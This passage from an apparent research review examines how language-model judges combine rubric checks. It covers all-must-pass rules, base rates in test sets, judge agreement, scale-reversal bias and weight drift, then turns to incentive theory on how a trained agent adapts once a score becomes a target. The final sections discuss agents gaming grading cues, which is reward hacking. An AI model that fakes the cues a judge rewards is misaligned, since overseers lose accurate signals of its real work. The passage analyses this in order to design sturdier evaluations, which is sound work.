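To test the combining rule by itself, researchers can keep the judge's answers and change only the formula. Asgari and colleagues did this with a set of checks that Opus had written for the security reports. When a report had to pass every check, only 5.6% of the correct reports passed. When the rule allowed one failure, 69.4% passed on the same answers.

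An all-must-pass rule makes every check a veto, which magnifies the judge's errors. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct answers, and these mistakes are independent, a correct answer passes all ten with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

So the rubric rejects 40% of the good work, although every check on it is right 95% of the time and none would look wrong to a reviewer. A rule that allows one failure adds the ten ways of failing exactly one check, which brings the pass rate to

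$$0.95^{10} + 10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{9} \approx 0.91$$

A sum of ten equally weighted checks with a pass mark of 0.70 allows three failures and passes about 99.9%, but an answer with one disastrous fault can then pass because its other scores make up for it. Assuming that the checks were independent worked well for the security reports. Asgari and colleagues multiplied together the checks' pass rates on correct reports within each environment, and for 12 versions of the rubric the result was within two percentage points of the true rate of passing every check.

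They saw the same effect with human labels. RAGTruth is a collection of answers and news summaries that language models wrote from given source texts, in which annotators marked anything the sources didn't support. SummEdits contains summaries that people labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the original. Opus wrote ten general checks for each dataset, in order of importance. Sonnet judged 160 responses from RAGTruth and 146 summaries from SummEdits, first with a free verdict and then with the top three, six or ten checks under an all-must-pass rule:

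| Method | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: bad caught | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: bad caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 76.7% | 83.6% |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, we can average the two rates, and the free verdict does well on that measure. On RAGTruth the average is 84% for the free verdict, 85% with three checks and 68% with ten. On SummEdits it is 84% for the free verdict and 80% with ten checks. A developer who cares far more about catching bad work could still prefer the checklist, but on RAGTruth the last four checks rejected many more good answers without catching any more bad ones.

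One check, which forbade conclusions or generalisations beyond what the source directly supported, failed 21 or 22 of the 40 good answers to questions, depending on the run. Another, which forbade merging passages, failed 15 to 17. Answering a question from several passages usually means merging them and drawing a modest conclusion, and the annotators had accepted this. When an answer must pass every check, the overall pass rate for good answers can't be higher than their pass rate on the check that fails the most of them, which here was less than half.

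The mistakes weren't independent this time, and the same answers must often have failed several checks. A third check, for unsupported answers, failed 11 to 14 of the 40. If the three checks had failed answers independently, only about 19% of the good answers would have passed all three, but 34% passed all ten. Allowing one failure would therefore help less here than the calculation for independent mistakes suggests.

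When Sonnet read the same ten RAGTruth checks as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of the good responses instead of 41.2%. Asgari and colleagues attribute the difference to the combining rule, since the paragraph contains the same requirements. The rule probably does explain most of it, because a judge that reads the whole paragraph can excuse a borderline inference if everything else is fine, and an all-must-pass rule doesn't allow that. But the checklist also made the judge answer yes or no on every requirement, and it may have said "no" more readily than when weighing the response as a whole. The jump from 5.6% to 69.4% is cleaner evidence for the rule's effect, because the yes-or-no answers stayed the same.

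### How a test full of flaws hides the problem

A rubric that rejects nearly everything can look excellent in testing. Developers often build a test set by planting defects, so most of its items are bad. On a set of 90 flawed reports and 10 correct ones, the rubric that passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones would be right about 89 times, nearly always by rejecting, compared with 90 times if it rejected every report unread.

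With equal numbers of flawed and correct reports, the same rubric is right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. In ordinary use, where perhaps 95% of reports are fine, it would be right about 10% of the time. The rubric and the judge are the same in all three cases, and only the share of flawed reports changes.

This can lead a developer to choose the wrong rubric. Asgari and colleagues compared the over-strict rubric with the hand-written one on a larger set, which included omissions that neither rubric's author had anticipated. The over-strict rubric had the higher accuracy whenever flawed reports made up more than 80% of the set. Reporting the two rates separately avoids the problem. It also matters when a rubric is revised, because Asgari and colleagues found that a model asked to review a rubric tends to add its own requirements.

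### Agreement between judges and with experts

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compared overall ratings with checklist scores using the same rubric for both, which makes the comparison fairer than in most studies. Sixteen language models continued 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. For each conversation, GPT-5.2 wrote a list of checks, about 13 on average. Three judges from different companies read the list and rated each response from 1 to 10. They also answered each check with yes or no, and the checklist score was the number of checks passed.

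The two judges that differed most put only 7 of the 16 models in the same position when they gave overall ratings, compared with 14 when they used the checklist. The underlying difference is smaller than those counts suggest, since the average correlation between the judges' rankings was already .986 with overall ratings and rose to .998 with the checklist. Still, the judges disagreed about first place. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the other two judges chose GPT-5.2.

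Malaquias Junior and colleagues then removed about a third of the checks, and the three judges agreed on all 16 positions in the ranking. This agreement is weaker evidence, because one of the filters removed any check that the two best models failed and the worst one passed, and filtering by the ranking tends to produce agreement about it.

A more basic limitation is that the judges could agree and still be wrong, because a shared checklist moves some of the bias from the judges to whoever wrote the list. GPT-5.2 wrote the checks and was also one of the 16 models, so if its checks favour its own habits, all three judges will reproduce that preference.

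Comparing scores with human labels is a better test, though the results depend on what the scores are for. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) had a language model grade search results on exactness, coverage, topicality and fit with the context, then combined the four grades into one relevance label. Ranking search engines by these labels gave almost the same order as ranking them by human labels, with a rank correlation of .99, higher than competing methods achieved. The labels were more generous than the human ones, but equally so for every engine. Such leniency doesn't harm a ranking, but it would let bad work through if there were a fixed pass mark.

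Developers have also compared checklists with legal experts. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, report that DeCE, which grades legal answers on separate criteria, correlated at .78 with the judgments of four legal experts. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) makes a similar case for its own method, using experts' ratings of correctness and relevance, but several of the methods it is compared with only measure word overlap, as ROUGE does, and are easy to beat. A high correlation with experts is a good reason to use a method, but it doesn't show that the separate criteria produced the correlation, because a strong judge with the same instructions might have done as well with one overall grade.

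### Judging research proposals

Writing down what makes a good answer is much harder for a research proposal than for any of these tasks, because a proposal's value depends on results nobody has yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. If AI systems are going to do more of this research, someone or something has to decide which of their ideas are worth pursuing.

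Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why defences that do well in tests fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. At first they agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

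Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. The best language model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and all the others were within the range of chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so the accuracy figures average over both orders.

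A rubric seemed to help. When the models saw the instructions that the researchers had used, Fable's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 40% to 55%. Three other models gained between one and five points. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so only the larger gains are meaningful. The models still gave an overall preference, and TASTE does not test separate checks or a formula.

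The models also didn't fully follow the rubric, which instructed the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. When two proposals responded to the same question, the models' written reasons suggested that they had chosen on this basis anyway 42% of the time. Fable was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

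This is a weakness of rubric-guided holistic verdicts, because a judge can read that something shouldn't count and count it anyway. A formula with no check for whether the question was answered couldn't count that directly, though it might still affect the judge's answers to other checks. The simplest remedy here was to hide the distracting information, which works for either kind of judge.

It's doubtful that a checklist would close the rest of the gap. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the researchers' discussions to find out why they disagreed:

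| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different values for importance, tractability and novelty, or different ways of combining them | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
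| Other | 19% |

A formula could settle some of the disagreements in the second row by making everybody use the same weights. It wouldn't help with the 55% of disagreements that were problems of observation, which arose because the researchers had read, known or expected different things. They would just disagree about the answer to a check like "Will this technique generalise?" instead of the verdict.

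The comparison may also underrate both the researchers and Fable. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that Fable had reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the web. Fable scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest.

Other tests suggest that free verdicts on research change easily with the prompt or set-up. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older open model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, recognised 5.4% of the weak proposals with a standard prompt and 55.6% with a more aggressive one. The second prompt also made it reject a quarter of the strong proposals, all of which it had previously accepted. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes in the set-up can produce very different verdicts on novelty. A developer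 who uses one prompt and has nothing to check its verdicts against can't tell whether the judge is too lenient or too harsh.

The labels in TASTE are preferences, so a model could score below 77% because its taste differs from these ten researchers' and is occasionally better. *TasteVal* (2026) avoids this problem by using the measured results of experiments as its standard, and the best model beat the expert baseline on it. Measured results are also an incomplete standard, because an experiment can turn out exactly as a judge predicted and still not have been worth four months of work.

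## How stable and how explainable a model's own weighting is

A judge that gives one overall verdict must decide how much each consideration counts, but researchers can't observe this weighting directly. They study it in two main ways. They can have the judge score the same content in many different wordings and measure how much the score changes. Or they can have it score several aspects of each case as well as the whole, then calculate how well the aspect scores predict the overall verdict.

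### One travel plan in 55 wordings

In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had judges score travel plans for groups whose members want different things. They expanded five real requests to groups of two, three, five and eight travellers, and prepared a good, a middling and a poor plan for each group, 60 in all. Scripts and a language model produced 55 altered versions of each plan. Some changed only the layout or phrasing, while others changed the order in which the plan discussed the travellers or moved the passage about the worst-served traveller. The facts, prices and list of satisfied requirements stayed the same, so a consistent judge should give every version of a plan the same score.

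Three language models scored the plans from 1 to 10, always picking the most probable next word. That setting should remove randomness, but only Gemini 3 Flash gave identical scores to identical inputs. On middling plans for five travellers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores varied more across repeated runs on the same text (a variance of 1.77) than across rewordings (1.46).

Gemini's scores were no longer steady once the wording changed. One plan covered a weekend trip for a photographer, a person with limited mobility and a person who wanted to see the popular sights. Changing only the order in which the plan discussed the three people could move Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek's scores for five such orders ranged from 3.5 to 8.3.

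Zheng and colleagues then compared five ways of scoring, using only Gemini so that all of the variance came from the rewording:

- **Holistic:** the judge writes down evidence on five aspects of the plan, then gives one score.
- **Fixed-weight rubric:** the judge scores five dimensions, and a formula combines them with weights from 0.30 for meeting requirements down to 0.10 for resolving conflicts.
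- **Checklist:** the judge answers yes-or-no questions, three for each traveller plus some general ones, and a weighted sum gives the score.
- **Judge-chosen weights:** the judge scores each traveller's satisfaction and decides how much each traveller counts.
- **Equal weights:** a formula averages those same satisfaction scores.

The table gives the variance of the scores across rewordings of the same plan, for good and middling plans:

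| Scoring method | 2 travellers | 3 travellers | 5 travellers | 8 travellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| Fixed-weight rubric | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Checklist | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 2.22 |
| Judge-chosen weights | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Holistic scoring was the most stable method for two travellers. With eight, its standard deviation rose from about 0.7 points to 1.25, while that of the fixed-weight rubric hardly changed. Scores for poor plans didn't become less stable in larger groups, probably because they were already near the bottom of the scale.

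The checklist was less stable than holistic scoring for groups of two, three and eight, and only slightly more stable for groups of five, so a fixed formula doesn't guarantee a stable score. Part of the reason may be that a yes-or-no answer on a borderline point can only flip completely, whereas a rating can move by one point. But the checklist grows with the group, so each answer counts for less in a large group, and flips that were independent and equally common would increasingly cancel out. The variance doubled instead, so in large groups the rewordings must have flipped a larger share of the answers or flipped many of them in the same direction.

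Each number in the table comes from only ten plans, so the small differences mean little. Low variance also isn't enough to recommend a method. A judge that gave every plan a 6 would have zero variance, and the rubric's steadiness would be worth little if it also made the scores of good and bad plans more similar. Zheng and colleagues add that the rubric partly hides how the judge weighs one traveller against another. A judge that scores "meeting requirements" for a whole group still has to decide whose requirements matter most.

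They conclude that the instability comes more from how a plan presents its travellers than from surface changes in general. Their breakdown by type of rewording, averaged over the three judges, only partly supports this. With eight travellers, reordering them gave a variance of 0.85 and changing bullet styles and spacing gave 0.52, but ordinary paraphrasing gave 0.84.

### How much of the variance comes from the weights

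Weight drift is only one possible reason for an unstable score. The judge may also misread how satisfied each traveller would be. Zheng and colleagues separate the two with a simple model. Traveller $i$ has a true satisfaction $u_i$ and should have the weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1. The judge gets both slightly wrong, so its score is

$$\hat{R} = \sum_i (w_i + \eta_i)(u_i + \delta_i) + \varepsilon$$

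where $\eta_i$ is the drift in the weight, $\delta_i$ is the error in reading the satisfaction, and $\varepsilon$ is any other error. The drifts add up to zero, because extra weight for one traveller has to come from somebody else. If all the errors average out to zero, and the three kinds of error and the individual reading errors are independent, the variance of the score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{R}) = \sum_i w_i^2 \sigma_{\delta_i}^2 + \operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_i \eta_i u_i\Big) + \sum_i \sigma_{\eta_i}^2 \sigma_{\delta_i}^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

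From left to right, the terms are the variance from misreading, the variance from drifting weights, a usually small term for the two errors acting together, and the rest.

Suppose two travellers should count equally and their satisfactions are 9 and 3, so the right score is 6. The judge uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4 half of the time, and 0.4 and 0.6 the other half. This drift alone gives scores of 6.6 or 5.4, a variance of 0.36. If each satisfaction reading also has a standard deviation of 1 point, misreading adds 0.50 and the interaction between drift and misreading adds 0.02, for a total of 0.88. Fixing the weights at 0.5 each would lower this to 0.50. If both travellers had a satisfaction of 6, the same drift would hardly matter, because either set of weights would give a score of 6 when the readings were accurate.

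To measure drift in practice, Zheng and colleagues took the weights Gemini stated when it chose its own, and compared those for each version of a plan with the average over all versions of that plan. In one version of a plan for five people, Gemini rated two travellers' satisfaction at 1 and 2 and gave each a weight of 0.3, more than it usually did. The total was 3.7, whereas its average weights would have produced 4.4. This was supposedly one of the good plans, built to serve everybody fairly, so the ratings of 1 and 2 look more worrying than the change in the weights.

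Overall, drift in the stated weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in the scores. For eight travellers, it typically moved a score by 14% of the standard deviation across rewordings, and by 38% or more in the worst 5% of cases. Most of the instability in this experiment therefore came from observing, and no formula for combining the answers can fix that.

The 2% to 7% may be too low. For eight travellers, replacing Gemini's weights with equal ones cut the variance by a quarter, from 0.96 to 0.72. Unequal weights that a script set from the request alone did nearly as well. Zheng and colleagues also used these scripted weights in training. One possible explanation is that Gemini gave more weight to travellers it had just marked down, so its scoring and weighting errors reinforced each other. The model assumes that these errors are independent. In groups of two and five, fixing the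 weights made little or no difference.

The weights a judge states may also differ from the ones behind its holistic scores. Asking for weights may itself make the judge more careful, so the weights behind a holistic verdict could drift more than these figures show. Nobody can measure that drift directly, because a holistic verdict comes without stated weights.

### Predicting a verdict from the judge's own scores

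Regression can recover a judge's typical weights even when the judge never states them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, applied it to Arena-Hard Auto, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 difficult questions with those of a baseline model. They had the judge say which answer was better, and by how much, on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge also gave an overall verdict in the same reply.

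They call their measure schematic adherence. It is the share of the variance in the overall verdicts that the judge's own five scores explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict on case $i$, $\hat{o}_i$ is the regression's prediction of it, and $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict. A value of 1 means the five scores predict every verdict exactly. Feuer and colleagues tried a weighted sum and a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, and kept the better result.

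| Judge | Weighted sum | With squares and products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .70 | .74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .52 | .55 |
| QwQ-32B with reasoning | .46 | .48 |
| QwQ-32B without reasoning | .37–.38 | .39–.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning | .26 | .29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning | .07–.10 | .10–.13 |

For a weighted sum, this measure is the square of $R_s$ in the lens model. GPT-4o-mini's .70 corresponds to an $R_s$ of about .84, close to the .83 that Karelaia and Hogarth found for human experts. DeepSeek without reasoning reached about .3, so its overall verdicts were only weakly related to the scores it had just given. These judges are all old or small now, and current models may do much better.

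The flexible formula, which included squares and products of the five scores, explained only two to four percentage points more than the weighted sum. If the judges had been combining the scores in a way that a weighted sum can't express, the gap should have been larger.

### Bias, noise or knowledge

Feuer and colleagues treat the unexplained variance as a failure to follow the rubric. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), goes further and calls it implicit bias. Feuer and other co-authors had already reported, in *Style Outweighs Substance*, that model judges implicitly put style above factuality and safety. But without known outcomes, a regression can't show whether the unexplained variance is bias, noise or useful knowledge.

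Part of the unexplained variance could come from the judge following its prompt, which told it to consider how much each criterion should count for the particular task. Suppose half the tasks are programming, where the judge counts only correctness, and half are creative writing, where it counts only style. If the two scores are uncorrelated, one weighted sum for all the tasks explains only half of the variance, even though the judge applied a sensible rule perfectly.

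That defence is weak here, because Feuer and colleagues also found that the judges' scores on most criteria had rank correlations above .93. If individual verdicts follow the same pattern, it hardly matters which criterion the judge counts. In the example, a correlation of .93 would raise the share that one weighted sum explains from half to more than 96%. Weights that change with the task could then account for only a small part of the unexplained share.

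Some of the missing variance comes from how the researchers collected the scores. When their software couldn't find a score in the judge's reply, it recorded a tie. This happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's scores in two runs without reasoning, and for a third of GPT-3.5's scores on safety. A false tie on one criterion weakens the link between that criterion and the verdict. These failures are too few to explain the missing 90% of the variance, but they make DeepSeek's judgment look worse than it was.

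Running the judge twice on the same answers would show how much of the unexplained variance is noise. If the overall verdicts from the two runs correlated at .90, about 10% of their variance would be noise, and at least 16 of the 26 percentage points that GPT-4o-mini's scores left unexplained would have to come from something stable. A developer needs data on outcomes to tell whether this stable part is useful information or bias. It is useful information missing from the rubric if it predicts which code later breaks, but bias if it predicts only how long the answer is.

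High adherence doesn't prove good judgment either. A strong halo effect would also bring $R^2$ near 1, and the correlations above .93 suggest that it did, at least in part.

Averaging over many cases hides the part of the verdicts that the criteria don't explain. After Arena-Hard Auto had turned the verdicts into a ranking of models, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the ranking. Feuer and colleagues see this as false reassurance. It may be good enough for ranking models, because unexplained parts that differ from question to question mostly cancel out, but that doesn't help an overseer who has to decide whether to accept one piece of work.

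### When 1 means excellent

A judge can also be perfectly repeatable for a bad reason. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether judges respond to the descriptions in a rubric or to the numbers attached to them. The study reversed the scale, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", and kept the descriptions the same. A judge that goes by the descriptions should give 1 where it used to give 5, so subtracting the new score from 6 should recover the old one.

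Judges sometimes disagree with themselves anyway, so Kim and colleagues first measured how often each judge repeated its score on the normal scale. They then subtracted how often the converted reversed score matched the normal one. On a set of news summaries the results for three of the seven judges were:

| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
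| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 show almost the same amount of disagreement when the scale is reversed. Gemma gives almost identical answers when nothing changes, so nearly all of its disagreement comes from the direction of the numbers. Most of GPT-5.4's disagreement is ordinary inconsistency, which also occurs when nothing changes. A developer who chose between them for repeatability would therefore choose Gemma, even though it depends more on the direction of the numbers.

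Reversing the scale reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five datasets, and by more than two percentage points in 30 of them. On the summaries, the effect for most judges was smallest when they checked claims against the source text and largest when they rated coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges are steadier when they have something external to check against. But in another dataset, safety was among the criteria that reversal affected most, even though its standards were fairly explicit.

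Averaging the normal score with the converted reversed score usually helped. It improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases across two datasets. On datasets where the task is to identify the better of two answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases. On one of these, Gemma's accuracy rose from 82.8% to 85.9%. Some of this gain may come from half-point scores breaking ties.

A formula that uses ratings from 1 to 5 as its cues inherits this bias. Yes-or-no checks may avoid it, but Kim and colleagues didn't test them. Other design details can also change how strict a judge is. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models classify answers as accurate or inaccurate. Changing the design rarely affected how often the judges were right, but a detailed prompt could lower their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching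 models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

### Agreement between judges

Agreement between different judges is the usual evidence that a checklist has made grading less arbitrary. In *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), AI agents research unsolved biomedical questions, such as whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. These questions have no answer key, so Jeong had a strong model write five to eight checks for each one, weighted from 1 to 3, and then kept the list fixed. The checks cover facts an answer should mention, uncertainties it should admit, claims it should back with evidence and mistakes it should avoid. The judge marks each check as met, partly met or not met, and the score is the weighted sum of these marks.

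The rank correlation between judges rose from .35, when they scored the answers on a few abstract dimensions, to .82 with the frozen checklists. The formula probably contributed little to this increase, because the old method also scored separate dimensions. The biggest change was that every judge now had the same concrete questions about a given answer.

Judges can easily agree without being accurate. If the only check were "Is the answer longer than 300 words?", any two judges would agree nearly perfectly but learn almost nothing about the research. As in *Prosa*, a model wrote the checks, so all the judges share any bias in them. Jeong has left the comparison with human experts to later work.

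*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies the social sciences' old distinction between reliability and validity to model judges. Random errors make a measurement unreliable, so repeating it gives different results, while systematic errors make it invalid, so it measures something other than what it should. Repetition and comparisons between similar judges can reveal random errors, but not a systematic error the judges share, because they will agree with one another.

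A judge can match many human labels for the wrong reason, because the labels often correlate with features like length or formatting. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) used five public datasets to test judges that were blind to the quality in question, and these judges still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels.

Adding judges to a panel helps less if they are closely related. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), judges from different model families disagree 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after allowing for differences in how they use the scale. Five judges from one company may look like a consensus when they are closer to one opinion repeated. In the same study, model judges were more consistent with themselves than human experts were, so self-consistency is an easy standard for them to meet.

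### Recalculating a verdict and explaining it

With a formula, anyone can see exactly how the observations were combined. If the pass mark is 0.70 and a coding agent's report scores exactly that, anyone can work out that one more failed check would have made it fail. A holistic verdict doesn't allow this calculation, but an outsider can ask the judge for its reasons, or change the report and run the judge again.

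Asking for reasons takes much less work, but the answer may not describe how the judge reached its verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues had two open models answer checks about medical and scientific answers. The models gave a verdict alone, or with a critique written before or after it. A larger model then decided whether each critique logically supported its verdict.

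In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often than critiques written before it. But a critique written afterwards can't have influenced the verdict. Agreement between the two therefore shows only that the judge can defend its verdict, which a fluent writer could do for almost any verdict.

A critique can affect the verdict if the judge writes it first, but it doesn't always improve the verdict. Judges that gave the verdict first were the most accurate in five of the eight settings, measured against the majority view of three stronger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. Judges that wrote no critique gave the most repeatable verdicts.

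A judge's reasons can leave out what affected its score, even when it writes them first. For the travel plans, the holistic judge had to write down evidence on five aspects, such as the timetable and fairness, before scoring each plan. Changing the order of the travellers still moved some scores by two points, which reasons about the timetable can't explain because the timetable hadn't changed.

Weights that the judge chooses and writes down can mislead in a similar way. An outsider who saw Gemini's weights for the five travellers could check the sum and find no error. They would need to see the other versions of the plan to learn that Gemini usually weighted the same people differently.

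A fixed formula avoids that problem, but how the judge reads each cue remains as opaque as before. Smaller questions leave less unexplained in each answer, though judges can disagree even on a very narrow one. Jeong asked whether the papers that AI agents cited supported the agents' claims. One judge found that 15.9% of the working citations pointed to the wrong paper, and a judge from another model family found 10.6%.

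A person can check a judge's answer to a narrow question. The checklist for the travel plans required the judge to cite evidence from the plan for every item, so an auditor could look up the passage and answer the question again. An auditor who disagrees with the judge can see which item they disagree on and how much it changed the score. If each had given only an overall grade, such as a 6 and an 8, the auditor would first have to find out whether they had read the plan differently or only weighed its qualities differently.

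## What incentive theory predicts when the score becomes a target

Economists and computer scientists have studied what happens to a cue when the party being judged adapts to it, as an AI model does in training. Most of this work is about people, such as pupils, workers and website owners, but much of the mathematics applies to any party that seeks a high score.

### Goodhart's law and the work nobody measures

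Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's original is about patterns that really existed. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that such a pattern may be sound but depends on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

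Suppose nobody grades coding agents on whether their reports list the files they changed, and only careful agents include the list. The list is then a good sign of careful work. Once the list earns a point, careless agents write one too, and it no longer distinguishes the two groups. Data collected before the list earned a point were correct, but they described agents whose only reason to write it was care.

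Rewarding performance on a measure can also harm work that nobody measures. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills covered by the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total effort. Pay is a fixed wage plus an amount proportional to measured performance. One of their examples is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and without any attention to detail the job is worthless. The best contract then has no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

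To see why, suppose the builder is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and will divide the hours between speed and detail as the owner likes. Any bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent on detail, so the builder spends all 40 hours on speed.

This result depends on the builder being willing to do some good work without a bonus. A language model similarly has some abilities and habits before anyone rewards it, so leaving a task out of training may be better than rewarding only the part a judge can see. The result also depends on the tasks competing for effort. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking, the best reward for test scores in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would be larger.

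### Known rules and the cost of faking

Computer scientists usually start with a published rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which a Jury announces which inputs it will accept. A Contestant sees the rule and may spend money or effort to change their input before the Jury applies the rule. Both sides know how much each change takes. The Jury wants to judge the original input correctly, so every change counts as a distortion in this model.

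Their example is a school that learns that pupils from homes with many books do well, and starts admitting pupils based on the number of books at home. Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with at least 100 books, and every family would buy up to 40 more to get a place. With a cut-off of 100, a family with 60 books can get a place by buying 40 more. With a cut-off of 140, only families that already had at least 100 will buy enough to qualify, so the school admits exactly the pupils it wants. But a family with 110 books, which already had enough for the school's purposes, has to buy 30 that it won't read.

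Raising the cut-off works because gaming costs everyone the same. If some families can get books at half price, they will buy up to 80, so those with 60 books will still reach 140. Hardt and colleagues prove that when the costs have no simple structure, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the easier goal of finding a rule that no small change would improve.

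Changing behavior in response to a score can be useful, as when a student studies for an exam. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, therefore ask when a scoring rule will lead an agent to choose useful effort over gaming. In their model, the agent can divide a limited amount of effort among several activities, and the evaluator sees only the resulting features, such as test and homework scores.

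Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both scores, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to only one of them. Cheating is then the quicker way to raise either score. But if the final grade is the average of the two, an hour of studying adds 2 points to it and an hour of cheating adds 1.5. Studying raises the grade faster as long as each score counts for less than two thirds of it. If cheating added 5 points, no weighting would make studying the faster way to raise the grade, because half an hour of cheating on each piece of work would raise both scores by 2.5.

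Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove a general result that favours weighted sums. If any rule that never lowers the score when a feature increases can make the agent choose the effort the evaluator wants, then some weighted sum can too. Diminishing returns to effort affect which weights are right, but not whether suitable weights exist.

Finding those weights is hard because the evaluator has to know how every kind of effort affects every feature. Rubric writers rarely know how hard a check is to fake compared with doing the work. They can still apply the lesson of the classroom example by choosing checks that the same honest work would satisfy together but that an agent would have to fake one by one. For example, a correct repair to a program makes the tests pass, stops the customer's error and leaves a sensible log, each of which would take a separate trick to fake.

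### Giving less weight to cues that agents can fake

Agents also differ in how good they are at gaming, as the families with half-price books did. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much weight a designer should give to a score in that case. Each agent has a natural action $\eta$, which is what the agent would do if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability $\gamma$. For a website, $\eta$ might be its real relevance to a search, and $\gamma$ its owner's skill at manipulating search engines. The designer wants to know $\eta$ but sees only

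$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

where $\beta$ is the weight the designer gives to $x$, and $m$ is how easy $x$ is to manipulate. A larger weight leads to more gaming. If all agents had the same gaming ability, the designer could simply subtract the effect. When abilities differ, a high $x$ could mean high quality or skilful gaming.

In Frankel and Kartik's main numerical example, natural actions and gaming abilities vary equally and are uncorrelated, and $m$ is 1. Their formula for the average squared error gives these results when each rule also includes the best constant:

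| Weight on the score | How the designer chooses it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fits data from before anyone gamed the score | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Refits to new data until the weight stops changing | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Allows for gaming in advance and keeps to the choice | 0.29 |
| 0 | Ignores the score | 1.00 |

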